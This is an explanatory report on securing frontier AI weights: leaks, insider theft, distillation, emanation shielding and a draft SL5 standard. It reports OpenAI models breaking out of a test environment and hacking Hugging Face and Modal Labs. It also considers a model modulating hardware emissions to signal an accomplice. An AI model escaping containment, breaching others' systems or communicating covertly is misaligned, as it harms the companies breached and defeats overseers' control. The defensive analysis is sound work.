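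In February 2023, Meta announced Llama, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (James Vincent, 2023) reported that someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan about a week later. The largest model had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Meta asked some websites to remove copies but couldn't recall the ones people had already downloaded. In July it let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

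In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, soon confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The leaked model was a compressed version of an older one, watermarked to show its origin. Mensch suggested that the poster credit Mistral but didn't demand the model's removal.

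In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody needed to break into its servers. RAND's experts gave extra, less secure copies of the weights a top score of 5 for both classes of state attacker. These leaks suggest that such copies are risky even when no state is involved. Miqu also supports RAND's advice to assume that a thief will settle for lower precision, since people were keen to use the model in compressed form.

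### Insiders

The best-documented theft of AI secrets took place at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding was setting up an AI company in China and told investors he could build a similar machine by adapting Google's designs. He moved the documents to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned.

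Prosecutors said in the 2024 indictment that Ding had pasted text from Google's files into Apple's Notes program and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network.

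As far as the charges show, Ding took no weights. 2,000 pages of plain text come to about six megabytes, so the example file is more than 160,000 times larger. A limit on outgoing data that makes copying a terabyte impractical would not have slowed him down.

In a similar case, another US Department of Justice indictment accuses two Google employees of moving files, including trade secrets, to channels on an outside messaging platform. One allegedly moved hundreds of files. Prosecutors say the secrets later turned up on personal devices and on work devices at other companies.

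In October 2026, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors say he hid an audio recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in an executive meeting room he had no permission to enter. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) adds that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture. The case is still before the courts, and prosecutors haven't said what he wanted the recordings for.

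OpenAI thinks the recorder was in place from about September 28 until staff found it on September 30, and says a second one turned up in Alfozan's bag a few days later. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives details of the complaint. Prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). His lawyers argue that he was going to Saudi Arabia for paternity leave and always planned to come back. He is out on bond (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

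The case is relevant to shielded rooms even though the alleged target was speech rather than computer signals. Metal walls do not stop a recorder that stores audio until someone collects it. They could block a bug that transmits by radio, and Kanchwala reports that the complaint mentions chatbot questions about "live listening." Searching the room and controlling who enters it would work against both kinds of bug, and OpenAI's staff found this one within a few days without any shielding.

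### Break-ins and suppliers

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of new technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, Cade Metz (2024) reported in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. The public learned of the break-in more than a year later. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities because it had judged that the hacker was acting alone with no link to a foreign government.

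In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen some customer data from Mixpanel, a supplier that analyzed how people used OpenAI's website. The data included names and email addresses, which are useful for phishing, but no passwords or conversations. This loss was minor compared with the theft of a model.

OpenAI blamed its own models for a break-in in July 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported that they had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company. That company was Hugging Face. A week later, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, reported that the models had also compromised an account at the cloud firm Modal Labs. A leading developer had failed to contain software running on its own machines, so a developer that plans to rely on an isolated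 network should expect attempts to break the isolation from inside as well as outside.

### Distillation

The largest known campaigns against AI developers in 2026 collected model outputs without taking any files. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The US agencies' joint advisory describes similar campaigns amounting to billions of tokens.

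These campaigns are hard to stop because each request can look like an ordinary customer's. By Anthropic's figures, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could make in a few weeks. A limit low enough to stop one of these accounts would also annoy many paying customers, so the developer has to detect coordinated accounts.

An overall output limit won't help much either, because a commercial model has to send out large amounts of text. Ten billion tokens, at about four bytes each, take up 40 gigabytes, or 4 percent of the example file, and a popular service sends out far more than that.

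The imitation may lack abilities that the answers didn't reveal. But a company that mainly wants a competitive product may be better off with it than with a perfect copy that takes years to steal.

### What stays secret

Someone who picks up a computer's emanations from the next building copies nothing over the network and leaves no log entry, so the victim may never learn of the theft. States also have strong reasons to keep successful operations secret, and many of RAND's experts said they usually succeed. IAPS notes that Chinese state groups have stayed hidden in important American networks for months or even years, and that most AI companies don't have to report the break-ins they find.

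The lack of known cases proves little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each emanation theft has a 1 percent chance of becoming public (a guess, but a reasonable one for a passive attack). If spies had carried out 50 such thefts, there would still be a 60 percent chance that none had become public. That chance would fall to 5 percent after about 300 thefts, but there are too few frontier developers for 300 to be likely.

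The lack of public cases is very weak evidence that nobody steals weights through emanations, and it gives no reason to think that somebody does. Estimates of the risk have to rely on physics and on experiments such as Kraken. The public evidence suggests that stealing a whole frontier model this way is still far from feasible.

The record is slightly more informative about covert channels, because an inspector could find a hidden transmitter or a receiver in the next rack. If developers had to search their servers regularly and report what they found, several years without a discovery would be some evidence that such devices are rare. Nobody outside the companies currently knows how thoroughly they search.

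The distillation campaigns are further weak evidence that those three companies didn't have Claude's weights at the time, because a company that had them would have little reason to run thousands of fake accounts to imitate the model. An intelligence agency could still have the weights and not share them.

The record is much better evidence about insiders, because each case shows that a simple method worked. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge found Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," yet the uploads went on for about a year. Clumsy thieves are more likely to end up in court, so the public cases probably understate what skilled insiders have done. If a feeble thief could take 2,000 pages from Google, which has one of the best security teams in the industry, a trained one would probably have had little trouble.

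### Cheaper break-ins

Network attacks have become far cheaper since RAND's experts gave their scores. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, with no human help. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and the models did original security research to get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

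The test was easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A company with alert defenders might have caught the models early.

Even so, the price is surprisingly low compared with the budgets of RAND's attacker classes. The $1,000 budget of a hobbyist (OC1) operation would pay for five such runs, and the $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation would pay for 59. Hobbyists can't normally use GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but the best downloadable models are only some months behind it.

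CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned on November 24 of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Criminals combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

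For most developers, cheaper network attacks are a reason to spend the next dollar on network defenses. Suppose a developer faces a 20 percent risk of theft over the network and a 5 percent risk through emanations, ignoring other routes. Closing the emanation route lowers the total risk by four percentage points. If cheaper attacks raise the network risk to 60 percent, the same shielding lowers the total by only two points, because the weights will probably be stolen over the network anyway.

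The developer might respond by isolating the machines that hold the weights. If that cuts the network risk to 5 percent, emanations account for about half of the remaining risk, and shielding would lower the total by 4.75 percentage points, slightly more than at the start.

That example leaves out the people and suppliers that an isolated system still depends on. Technicians replace its parts, and someone has to carry in software updates. An attacker who can no longer get in over the network will probably try to exploit these people and suppliers before trying to intercept emanations, so isolation increases the need for vetting and inspections at least as much as the need for shielding.

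AI could also make covert channels easier to build, because a model that can do original security research may be able to write the malware that sends data out by radio. The attacker would still have to get the malware onto an isolated machine and put a receiver within range.

### Fewer people and two approvals

The cheapest way to reduce the insider risk is to let fewer people copy the weights. Nevo's example in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris had 50 employees with full access, each with a 2 percent chance of leaking. The developer could cut that number, or require two people to approve every copy, or do both:

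| People with access | Chance of a leak if one person can copy the weights | Chance of a leak if two people must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |

The right-hand column is the chance that at least two of the employees are willing to leak. Treating this as the chance of a leak makes the rule look weaker than it is, because the two would also have to find each other and be able to approve each other's requests. If the system picks the second person at random, they may wait a long time to be paired. The figures also depend on the second person checking each request. Someone who approves 40 requests a day without reading them, or whose password the thief has stolen, adds almost no protection.

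Vetting instead lowers each person's chance of leaking. If it halved that chance from 2 percent to 1 percent, the risk with 50 people would fall from 64 percent to about 39 percent. Cutting the number of people from 50 to 25 would reduce the risk by almost the same amount, without questions about debts or foreign relatives. A developer that finds vetting legally awkward can therefore get much of the benefit by restricting access first.

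In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo thinks stricter screening of AI staff may require changes to employment law, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent. Nevo proposes that government agencies develop the screening process, partly so that it doesn't slow hiring too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further in their two highest levels of protection for research ideas, which include vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They think some of this may be impossible without government help.

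Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to reduce productivity less when they protect weights than when they protect ideas. A developer can keep weights in one place as a file, and most researchers can do their jobs through an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it, whereas ideas are in people's heads and conversations. They suggest that a company might reasonably hold its weights to the fourth level and its ideas only to the second. Their experts rated exploiting human and personnel weaknesses as a highly feasible way for every class of attacker, including amateurs, to steal ideas.

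Security rules that look free can easily cost more in lost productivity than equipment does. If new rules slowed down 1,000 researchers by 2 percent, and each researcher cost the company $1 million a year, the company would lose $20 million a year. (All three inputs are invented, though the pay is plausible for a frontier lab.) MIRI's upper estimate for enclosure parts was $26 million for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which is a one-time expense. The rules will usually stop more thieves than the enclosure, however.

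### Suppliers and output limits

Checks on suppliers stop some attacks that vetting employees can't, since the attacker may never meet an employee. Nevo proposes that the US Department of Commerce trace each component of AI systems from manufacture to deployment, including the shipping routes where someone could tamper with it. The government could then draw up a list of trusted suppliers, pay for American production of the most critical parts and keep a reserve of them, as it does with oil.

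No single company could do most of this. A developer can inspect deliveries and buy the same part from several makers, but it has little control over who makes the cables or power systems. Software is also a problem. Nevo points out that leading labs' code can run to billions of lines. Much of that code depends on code written by others.

Supplier checks are probably the best of these defenses against covert channels. The fastest channels in MIRI's survey all needed planted hardware, and a supplier is one of the few parties that could plant it without entering the building. Supplier checks don't prevent side channels, because genuine chips also leak information.

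Output limits slow theft over the network equally, whether by a bribed employee, a hacker or planted software, but they don't keep anyone out. They don't stop the theft of small secrets such as Ding's documents or a decryption key, and they don't slow data leaked by radio.

| Defense | Theft routes it hinders | Main cost | Effect on emanation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Bribery, extortion, stolen passwords | Slower work for those who lose access | Fewer people who could plant a receiver, if the cut also covers the server rooms |
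| Two-person approval | A lone insider, a single stolen password | A second person's time for each request | Harder to install a device, if the rule also covers maintenance |
| Vetting | Planted agents, employees under pressure | Slower hiring, possible legal changes | Fewer willing helpers inside the building |
| Supplier checks | Tampered equipment and code | Inspectors, delays, less choice of parts | Fewer planted transmitters |
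| Output limits | Bulk copying over the network | Engineering, less freedom to use the weights | None on the signal itself |
| Isolated network | Remote break-ins | Awkward updates, limits on serving customers | None on the signal itself |

Four of the six defenses also make an emanation attack harder, mainly because most such attacks need a person or device close to the machines. Shielding helps much less against the other theft routes. It can block a planted transmitter, but it doesn't stop a bribed administrator from copying the file. A developer that isn't sure which threat is most serious should therefore prefer the defenses in the first four rows to a shielded room.

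None of these defenses has a published price that a developer could put in a budget. The only large figure in Nevo's proposal is "tens of billions" of dollars for government-owned AI facilities at the highest security level. Racks for 100,000 GPUs would cost about $5.6 billion at MIRI's prices, so much of the tens of billions may be the ordinary cost of a very large data center. Nevo doesn't say how much of it is for security, or for shielding in particular.

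Competition may discourage developers from investing in security more than the expense does. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that don't, and that it bears only part of the harm if a foreign state compromises its systems. The proposed solution is for the government to develop the tools in advance, so that companies can adopt them quickly if a model becomes important to national security. This would include helping industry build emission controls and tamper protection into standard hardware, even though the government has kept some of its tamper protection technology to itself.

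## The American cutback of emanation protection in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the US government concluded that it had bought far too much emanation protection for secrets kept at home. In 1993, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence set up the Joint Security Commission to design a simpler and cheaper security system for after the Cold War. In *Redefining Security* (1994), the commission advised agencies to stop using TEMPEST protection inside the United States unless they had specific evidence of a threat.

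### Spending by habit

By the 1980s, the military and its contractors were protecting ordinary office computers as well as cipher machines. *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined the cost. Nobody knew the Defense Department's total, but a department commission had estimated it at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The Air Force thought protection added about 25 percent to the price of equipment, while industry sources said it could more than double the price.

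Official policy didn't require all this. Since January 1984, national procedures had called for an evaluation of each site before anyone bought protection. That December, a Department of Defense memo, *TEMPEST Countermeasures Applied to Industry* (1984), exempted contractors' systems that handled nothing above Confidential, the lowest level of classification. At the next level, Secret, it allowed protection only where there was a "clear and compelling requirement". But GAO found officers at four Air Force sites who still insisted on approved equipment for all classified data processing without checking whether it was necessary. Two of the ten officers GAO visited didn't have a copy of the new procedures.

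Evaluations could save a lot of money. One contractor had planned two shielded enclosures, found that cheaper measures would be enough, and saved about $800,000. An Air Force office told another contractor to build an enclosure costing at least $500,000, but a specialist then worked out that about $90,000 of other protection was enough.

GAO also found the opposite mistake. Air Force auditors reviewed 214 contractor systems and found that most were processing classified information without the required TEMPEST inspection. An AI developer could make both mistakes by building an expensive shielded hall and never testing what a receiver in the parking lot can pick up.

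### The 1991 review and the commission's advice

In 1991, the CIA's inspector general called on the intelligence agencies to review their domestic TEMPEST requirements in light of the actual threat. According to the commission's chapter *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security*, this led to the conclusion that the agencies had apparently spent hundreds of millions of dollars protecting "a vulnerability that had a very low probability of exploitation." It is unclear whether the inspector general reached this conclusion or the agencies did in their later review. The commission does not give a period for the spending or a figure for the probability. The sum is rough, since the commission admits in another chapter, *Understanding Security Costs*, that "no one has a good handle on what security really costs."

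By 1994, many agencies were already waiving TEMPEST protection in the United States. They reasoned that a foreign government would be unlikely to risk an emanations attack in a country it didn't control, and that the attack required great expertise, a position close to the target and a lot of time. The commission agreed and called the domestic threat minimal, but it wanted to keep an active program overseas. One of its examples of waste was a renovation at an aerospace company, where two secret American programs demanded separate areas and TEMPEST protection so that neither could pick up the other's emanations. This raised the cost from $1.5 million to $3 million.

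Some agencies disagreed and kept their protection, believing that it deterred spies and that advances in technology would make eavesdropping easier. The commission still recommended against domestic TEMPEST measures "except in response to specific threat data," and then only with the approval of the most senior official in the department or agency.

The commission thought some of the savings from leaner security could go to other defenses. It found that most past losses of secrets involved insiders with clearances, and it knew of no documented case of a foreign agent breaking into a classified area inside the United States. It therefore wanted to spend more on vetting people and on securing computers and networks. RAND's scores and the recorded thefts from AI companies support much the same priorities today.

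### Deciding site by site

A case-by-case rule was already in force when the commission reported. NSTISSC, an interagency committee on the security of government computers and communications, had issued *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (1993) three months earlier. The rule required a trained government specialist, the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, to consider a site's location, the volume and sensitivity of its information, how long the information would stay valuable, how well the site controlled access, and the signals its equipment gave off. The specialist also determined the "inspectable space," the area around the equipment where eavesdropping was impractical or where someone had the legal authority to find and remove a listening device. If the site needed protection, the specialist recommended the cheapest measure that would keep those signals inside that space, and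 an official named by the agency's head made the decision. Some agencies gave the specialist a veto. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration's order for carrying out the rule, also titled *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities*, bars staff from buying TEMPEST equipment without the specialist's approval.

The commission worried that the rule contained no standard for measuring a facility, so specialists might treat similar sites differently and continue to overspend. The commission's own test was stricter because it required specific threat data, not just a general sense that spies might be interested. That test would almost always rule out shielding an AI data center, because passive eavesdropping leaves so little evidence.

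The government hasn't publicly checked how the cutback turned out. Chris Jaikaran and Peter Benson of the Congressional Research Service note in *Background on TEMPEST* (2026) that GAO has not reviewed TEMPEST at any agency since 1986. Public interest also faded. According to Route Fifty's *Curtains for the Tempest threat?* (2008), some practitioners dismissed stories of eavesdropping from hundreds of yards away and thought even a spy in the next hotel room would probably get only fragments. The precedent is therefore good evidence of what well-informed officials believed, but weaker evidence that they were right.

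### Where the precedent fits

A large AI data center in the United States resembles the sites the commission had in mind. A foreign agency would have to work near a guarded building, in a country whose police could arrest its people, and probably for a long time. The Kraken experiment suggests that collecting weights would take far longer than reading a typist's documents. Jaikaran and Benson add that the design of data centers incidentally gives them some protection, because many machines running at once mask one another's signals and the buildings keep outsiders at a distance.

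Guarded land is especially useful against a newer kind of attack, in which the spy transmits as well as listens. *InjectEave* (2026) describes how researchers in Hong Kong and Guangzhou aimed a radio signal at an electronic device. The device's circuits imprinted their activity on the signal, and its cables radiated the result back. TechSpot's *Researchers found a way to eavesdrop on headphones from 30 meters away* (2026) reports that sound could be recovered at that distance. In open air, a signal that travels out and back loses power with roughly the fourth power of distance, so moving the spy from 30 meters to 300 would weaken the signal by about 40 dB, compared with 20 dB for a spy who only listens. The spy could transmit with more power, but guards with a receiver would then be more likely to notice.

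A developer loses this advantage in a shared data center. The case for cutting protection is even weaker for sites abroad. The commission cites a classified study that found the overwhelming majority of technical attacks on US interests took place overseas. In 1995, NSTISSC circulated a list of countries that the National Security Agency considered hostile and "known to exploit compromising emanations." So American officials believed that other states used these methods but doubted that those states would take the risk inside the United States.

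The commission's judgment about the domestic threat is also stronger evidence than the lack of public cases. Its staff included people from the CIA and the NSA, and defectors or agents abroad can reveal an operation that left no trace at the target. But the commission thought the government's threat reporting was poor. One program manager waited 18 months for an assessment, which said that the local threat was low and that foreigners had no particular interest in the technology. Six months earlier, another part of the Defense Department had told the same manager about an established, aggressive foreign effort to collect it. Since officials disagreed so badly about an ordinary spying campaign, they may well have been overconfident about spying that leaves no trace.

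### Cheaper receivers and more valuable secrets

The Guangzhou and Hong Kong team used a commercially available software-defined radio, which leaves most of the signal processing to a computer. Jaikaran and Benson say that suitable equipment is now easy to buy, though they think less is known about the skill an attack requires. The commission already assumed in 1994 that off-the-shelf equipment would do, so this changes less than it seems to. It based its argument on the expertise, closeness and time a spy needed. Faster computers shorten the analysis and AI may supply some of the expertise, but a spy still has to get close to the target.

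The agencies that kept their TEMPEST protection were probably right that eavesdropping would become easier, but other attacks have become easier too. Jaikaran and Benson argue that conventional cyberattacks now work so well that spies need indirect methods only in the most unusual circumstances. Cheaper receivers increase the risk from emanations, but it is unclear whether they make it a larger share of the total risk.

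A better reason to doubt the precedent is that model weights may be far more valuable than most of the secrets it covered. In 1986, about 2,000 contractor facilities had computers authorized for classified work, and probably few of them held anything whose loss would have been a national disaster. The weights of the best AI models are stored in far fewer places. In its opening chapter, *Approaching the Next Century*, the commission made an exception for losses "so grave as to demand the highest reasonably attainable standard of security," even when an attack is unlikely to succeed and protection is expensive. Its examples were terrorists using weapons of mass destruction and an enemy who knows American battle plans in advance. It also left nuclear devices out of its review because other rules covered them. Someone who thinks stolen weights could do comparable harm can therefore agree with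 the commission about ordinary offices and still want shielding for the weights.

Some arithmetic shows how much the value matters. Protection that costs $C$ is worth buying if it lowers the chance of theft by more than

$$\Delta p = \frac{C}{L}$$

where $L$ is the loss from a theft. Suppose the aerospace company's extra $1.5 million protected information worth $10 million (an invented figure). It would have had to lower the chance of theft by 15 percentage points. At MIRI's upper estimate, $26 million of enclosure parts for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have to lower the chance by 2.6 points if losing the weights would cost $1 billion, and by only 0.026 points if it would cost $100 billion. Even that small reduction may be out of reach while other routes are wide open.

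The cost of protection has also changed with its type. The commission reported that a TEMPEST computer normally cost twice as much as an ordinary one. At that rate, protecting the GPUs would add about $5.6 billion to the cost of the same cluster, while a metal enclosure around standard racks would add less than 1 percent, based on MIRI's parts prices. The commission found that openly acknowledged classified programs spent 1 to 3 percent of their operating costs on security, and unacknowledged ones 3 to 10 percent. Operating costs aren't the same as hardware prices, but the comparison suggests that the enclosure's parts would be a modest expense for a government program.

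The exception for grave losses is easy to abuse, though, because most managers can convince themselves that their own secret is exceptional. The commission describes a manager who wanted a separate alarm on each drawer of a five-drawer safe, inside an area that already had an alarm. The exception also applies to every theft route, so a developer can't use it to justify a shielded hall while ignoring insiders.

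### A threat assessment that companies can't see

The commission wanted security managers to value the asset, identify the threats to it, look for weaknesses, compare the cost of possible defenses, and only then judge the risk and choose. An AI company can do most of this itself, because it knows what its models cost to train, can hire engineers to measure the signals its equipment emits, and can get quotes for metal shielding and filters. But it can't easily find out which states are able to read those signals and willing to try.

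The commission noticed that this step was often missing, and that people without threat information tended to plan for the worst case. Contractors already had this problem in 1994. A senior defense official asked for an unclassified report for a contractor security briefing, and it arrived six months later stamped "Secret, Not Releasable to Contractors." The threat annexes to the 1993 rule are still heavily redacted in the released version, and the FAA had to leave the threat criteria out of its order because they were classified.

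A company also can't copy the procedure by training its own specialist, because the 1993 rule requires a government employee. Developers therefore have to guess how much protection they need. Cautious ones may build far more than necessary, and those trying to save money may wrongly take the lack of news as a sign that they are safe.

In a March 2026 letter, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked GAO for a new investigation (Senator Wyden's office, 2026). They want it to cover the threat to private companies and to consider whether the government can safely release more information. It might be quicker for the government to lend developers its specialists. Someone with the right clearance could read the secret assessment, inspect the site and recommend a level of protection without explaining every reason. The developer would have to take some of the advice on trust, but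 a review would cost far less than shielding a hall unnecessarily or leaving a vulnerable one unshielded.

### Documents, speech and keys

The commission seems to have been thinking of readable documents. It wrote about computers, printers and electronic typewriters, and about spies who retrieve information "as it is being processed." Under the 1993 rule, the specialist counts pages, messages and screens. This reasoning fits an AI company's offices better than the machines that run its models.

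The commission discussed the protection of speech separately, under soundproofing and searches for hidden microphones. It recommended ending routine searches inside the United States because they had found few bugs in 40 years. The recorder found at OpenAI in 2026 is a reason for AI companies not to follow that advice.

Neither the commission's TEMPEST section nor the unredacted parts of the 1993 rule mention cipher keys. "Information" could include them, and the government knew of the danger. Jaikaran and Benson quote a federal standard from 2001 that lists cryptographic keys among the things a TEMPEST attack can reveal. But the commission's argument is weaker for keys. A spy reading documents may have to wait weeks for an interesting one, whereas the attack on a laptop through a wall needed only seconds of recording. A specialist who counted pages would also give a key almost no weight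 for volume, even if it unlocked a terabyte. The spy would still need to get close to the equipment and risk arrest, so part of the commission's case against domestic shielding still applies to keys, but its point about collection time does not.

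## The shielded rooms of the 2026 SL5 Standard

Version 0.1 of the draft SL5 standard, published by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026, requires TEMPEST protection at every site that can access a protected model, even without evidence of eavesdropping. The 1994 commission, by contrast, wanted specific evidence of a threat before any agency paid for such protection at domestic sites. The draft is the fullest statement so far of the view that the most secure AI sites must block theft through emanations as well as through easier routes.

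The 2026 SL5 Standard was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. It is meant mainly for a developer close to automating its own research. The standard predicts that such a company's best models will be worth more for internal research than for the answers the company sells, which would make it easier to disconnect the machines from the internet.

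The draft also calls for an isolated network, a hardware output limit, intensive vetting and supplier checks. Shielding helps most once a company has taken these measures, because they would narrow most of the easier theft routes.

### Red Zones, Black Zones and weight enclaves

A Red Zone is a hardened area where staff may store or process protected information. Every machine and desk connected to the protected network must be in one. A Black Zone has no network path to that information, though it may be in the same building as a Red Zone. The network can link several cities. Thiergart and colleagues mention an office in San Francisco, so some Red Zones would have strangers on the other side of the wall.

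Weight enclaves are isolated parts of the protected network that contain the machines with direct access to "covered models," which are those the company has decided need SL5 protection. The company trains, runs and adjusts the models there, using only code that it has tested and signed. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and any transfer that exceeds the enclave's output limit must leave on encrypted disks. Experiments designed by a model run outside the enclave but still in a Red Zone.

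The weights have two layers of metal around them, a shielded rack and a shielded room. The machines that run experiments need only the room.

### What the builders must install

The construction rules come from ICD 705, the US government's directive on SCIFs, with covered models in place of classified information.

| Requirement | Where it applies | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling without gaps, including around ducts and pipes | Red Zones | Break-ins, and leaks through openings |
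| No windows, except fixed and shielded ones that safety codes demand | Red Zones | Radio and optical leaks |
| Soundproofing | Red Zones | Eavesdropping through the walls |
| Radio shielding | Red Zones | Radio leaks to the outside |
| Dedicated power conditioning | Red Zones | Leaks along power lines |
| Wired equipment only, with no cameras or microphones | Red Zones | Wireless leaks and bugs |
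| Racks that weaken signals by 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz | Enclave machines that process covered models | Radio leaks to the rest of the room |
| Hardened, alarmed conduit for cables | Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone | Cable taps |

Some of these rules are stricter than the government's. In an ordinary SCIF, the conduit rule covers only unencrypted traffic, but the draft extends it to encrypted traffic. Under the 1993 rule, a government specialist decided site by site whether shielding was necessary, but Thiergart and colleagues want it for every Red Zone.

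The SL5 Standard also requires a site to meet only an "applicable subset" of ICD 705. The subset depends on whether the company wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage, runaway AI and the theft of research ideas. The standard doesn't specify which rules belong to which subset. Soundproofing is an obvious candidate to drop from a GPU hall, since it mainly protects conversations.

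The TEMPEST rule is hard to follow when designing a building because it refers to a 1992 government memorandum, *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics*. Judging by its title, the memorandum covers laboratory testing of equipment, so an architect may not learn from it how to shield a hall. A company that took the reference literally might think its servers had to pass the test, and passing could cost far more than building a metal room.

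### Two reasons for shielding the racks

Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons for the shielded racks, each in one sentence. Their first is that states can extract sensitive information from electromagnetic emissions. They cite no attack to support this and don't distinguish stealing keys from stealing weights, even though the public evidence for the two is very different.

Given the rest of the standard's design, protecting keys is the better reason for the shielded rooms. Each AI chip in an enclave has to store its own decryption keys in a protected part of the chip that the server can't read. This is good protection against a hacked server, but it puts keys in every rack, and a shielded cabinet around the HSMs would not cover them.

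The second reason is that an advanced AI model might alter its hardware's emissions to communicate secretly. The model would need enough control over its workload to shape the signal, and someone or something nearby would have to receive it. At 40 bits per second, the fastest software-only rate through metal in MIRI's survey, a 1,000-character message would take less than four minutes. Shielding might therefore be more useful for stopping a model from coordinating with an accomplice than for preventing its weights from leaking. The draft leaves other defenses specific to misaligned AI to later versions.

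### The case for building early

Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's earlier *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the target as three to six months. A company that starts construction only after making that decision will miss either target.

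Most developers are far from the point where shielding would be the next sensible purchase. Thiergart (2025) guessed in a conference talk, *Security*, that most leading labs had nearly finished SL2 or were getting solidly to SL3. In RAND's scores, side-channel defenses first appear at SL4. The argument for starting now is therefore about lead times, and it would hold even if shielding were the least urgent defense.

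The claim that large buildings take years is hard to dispute, but MIRI's retrofit design casts doubt on the claim that nobody can add the protection quickly to an existing site. MIRI thinks that tolerating a small leak makes such defenses "vastly cheaper and quickly scalable." However, the design is untested and would not reach 100 dB.

Nevo treats the question as open and wants the government to study which existing facilities are suitable for retrofitting. The draft's shielded racks also weaken the second claim a little, because a rack is equipment and not part of the building. If a manufacturer sold a rack that met the specification and could cool modern AI chips, a company could install it in a finished hall with enough space.

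The price of waiting depends mostly on how long the machines have to stop. At the rental price of about $2 per GPU-hour that Qaiss and colleagues quote, 100,000 idle GPUs cost about $34 million a week or $146 million a month. Suppose shielding costs $50 million whenever the company buys it, and that leaving room for it in a new building costs $5 million (both figures are invented). If the company waits, it pays the $5 million now and, with probability $q$, the $50 million plus the downtime $D$ later. In millions of dollars, building now is cheaper on average if

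$$50 < 5 + q\,(50 + D)$$

With a week of downtime, building now is cheaper if the chance of needing the shielding is above 54 percent. With a month, it is cheaper above 23 percent. A prototype would help settle this by showing how long installation takes. A retrofit that takes a year also misses the six-month target, which may matter more than cost to a company that expects to need SL5 quickly.

### Four open questions that set the price

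Thiergart and colleagues give no cost figures. Estimating the cost would have been hard because they leave open most of the choices that determine it. These include the TEMPEST zone class for Red Zones, the attenuation of the racks, how separate an enclave must be from everything else, and whether a company can approve its own site.

A zone class grades a place by how much signals weaken before they reach the nearest spot where a spy could listen. A signal that crosses 100 meters of guarded land is 40 dB weaker than it was at one meter. A data hall on a large rural site might therefore qualify for a lenient class and need little extra shielding, while the San Francisco office would need shielding for nearly all its protection. If the final standard sets one strict class for every Red Zone, companies with large sites will pay for shielding that duplicates the protection they already get from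 distance.

Whether racks must meet the NSA's full 94-106 specification or a reduced one is still an open question. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives an idea of the difference. Suppose a planted transmitter uses a band 1 GHz wide and, without shielding, its signal would reach the listener at 100 times the strength of the noise, which are assumptions that favor the thief.

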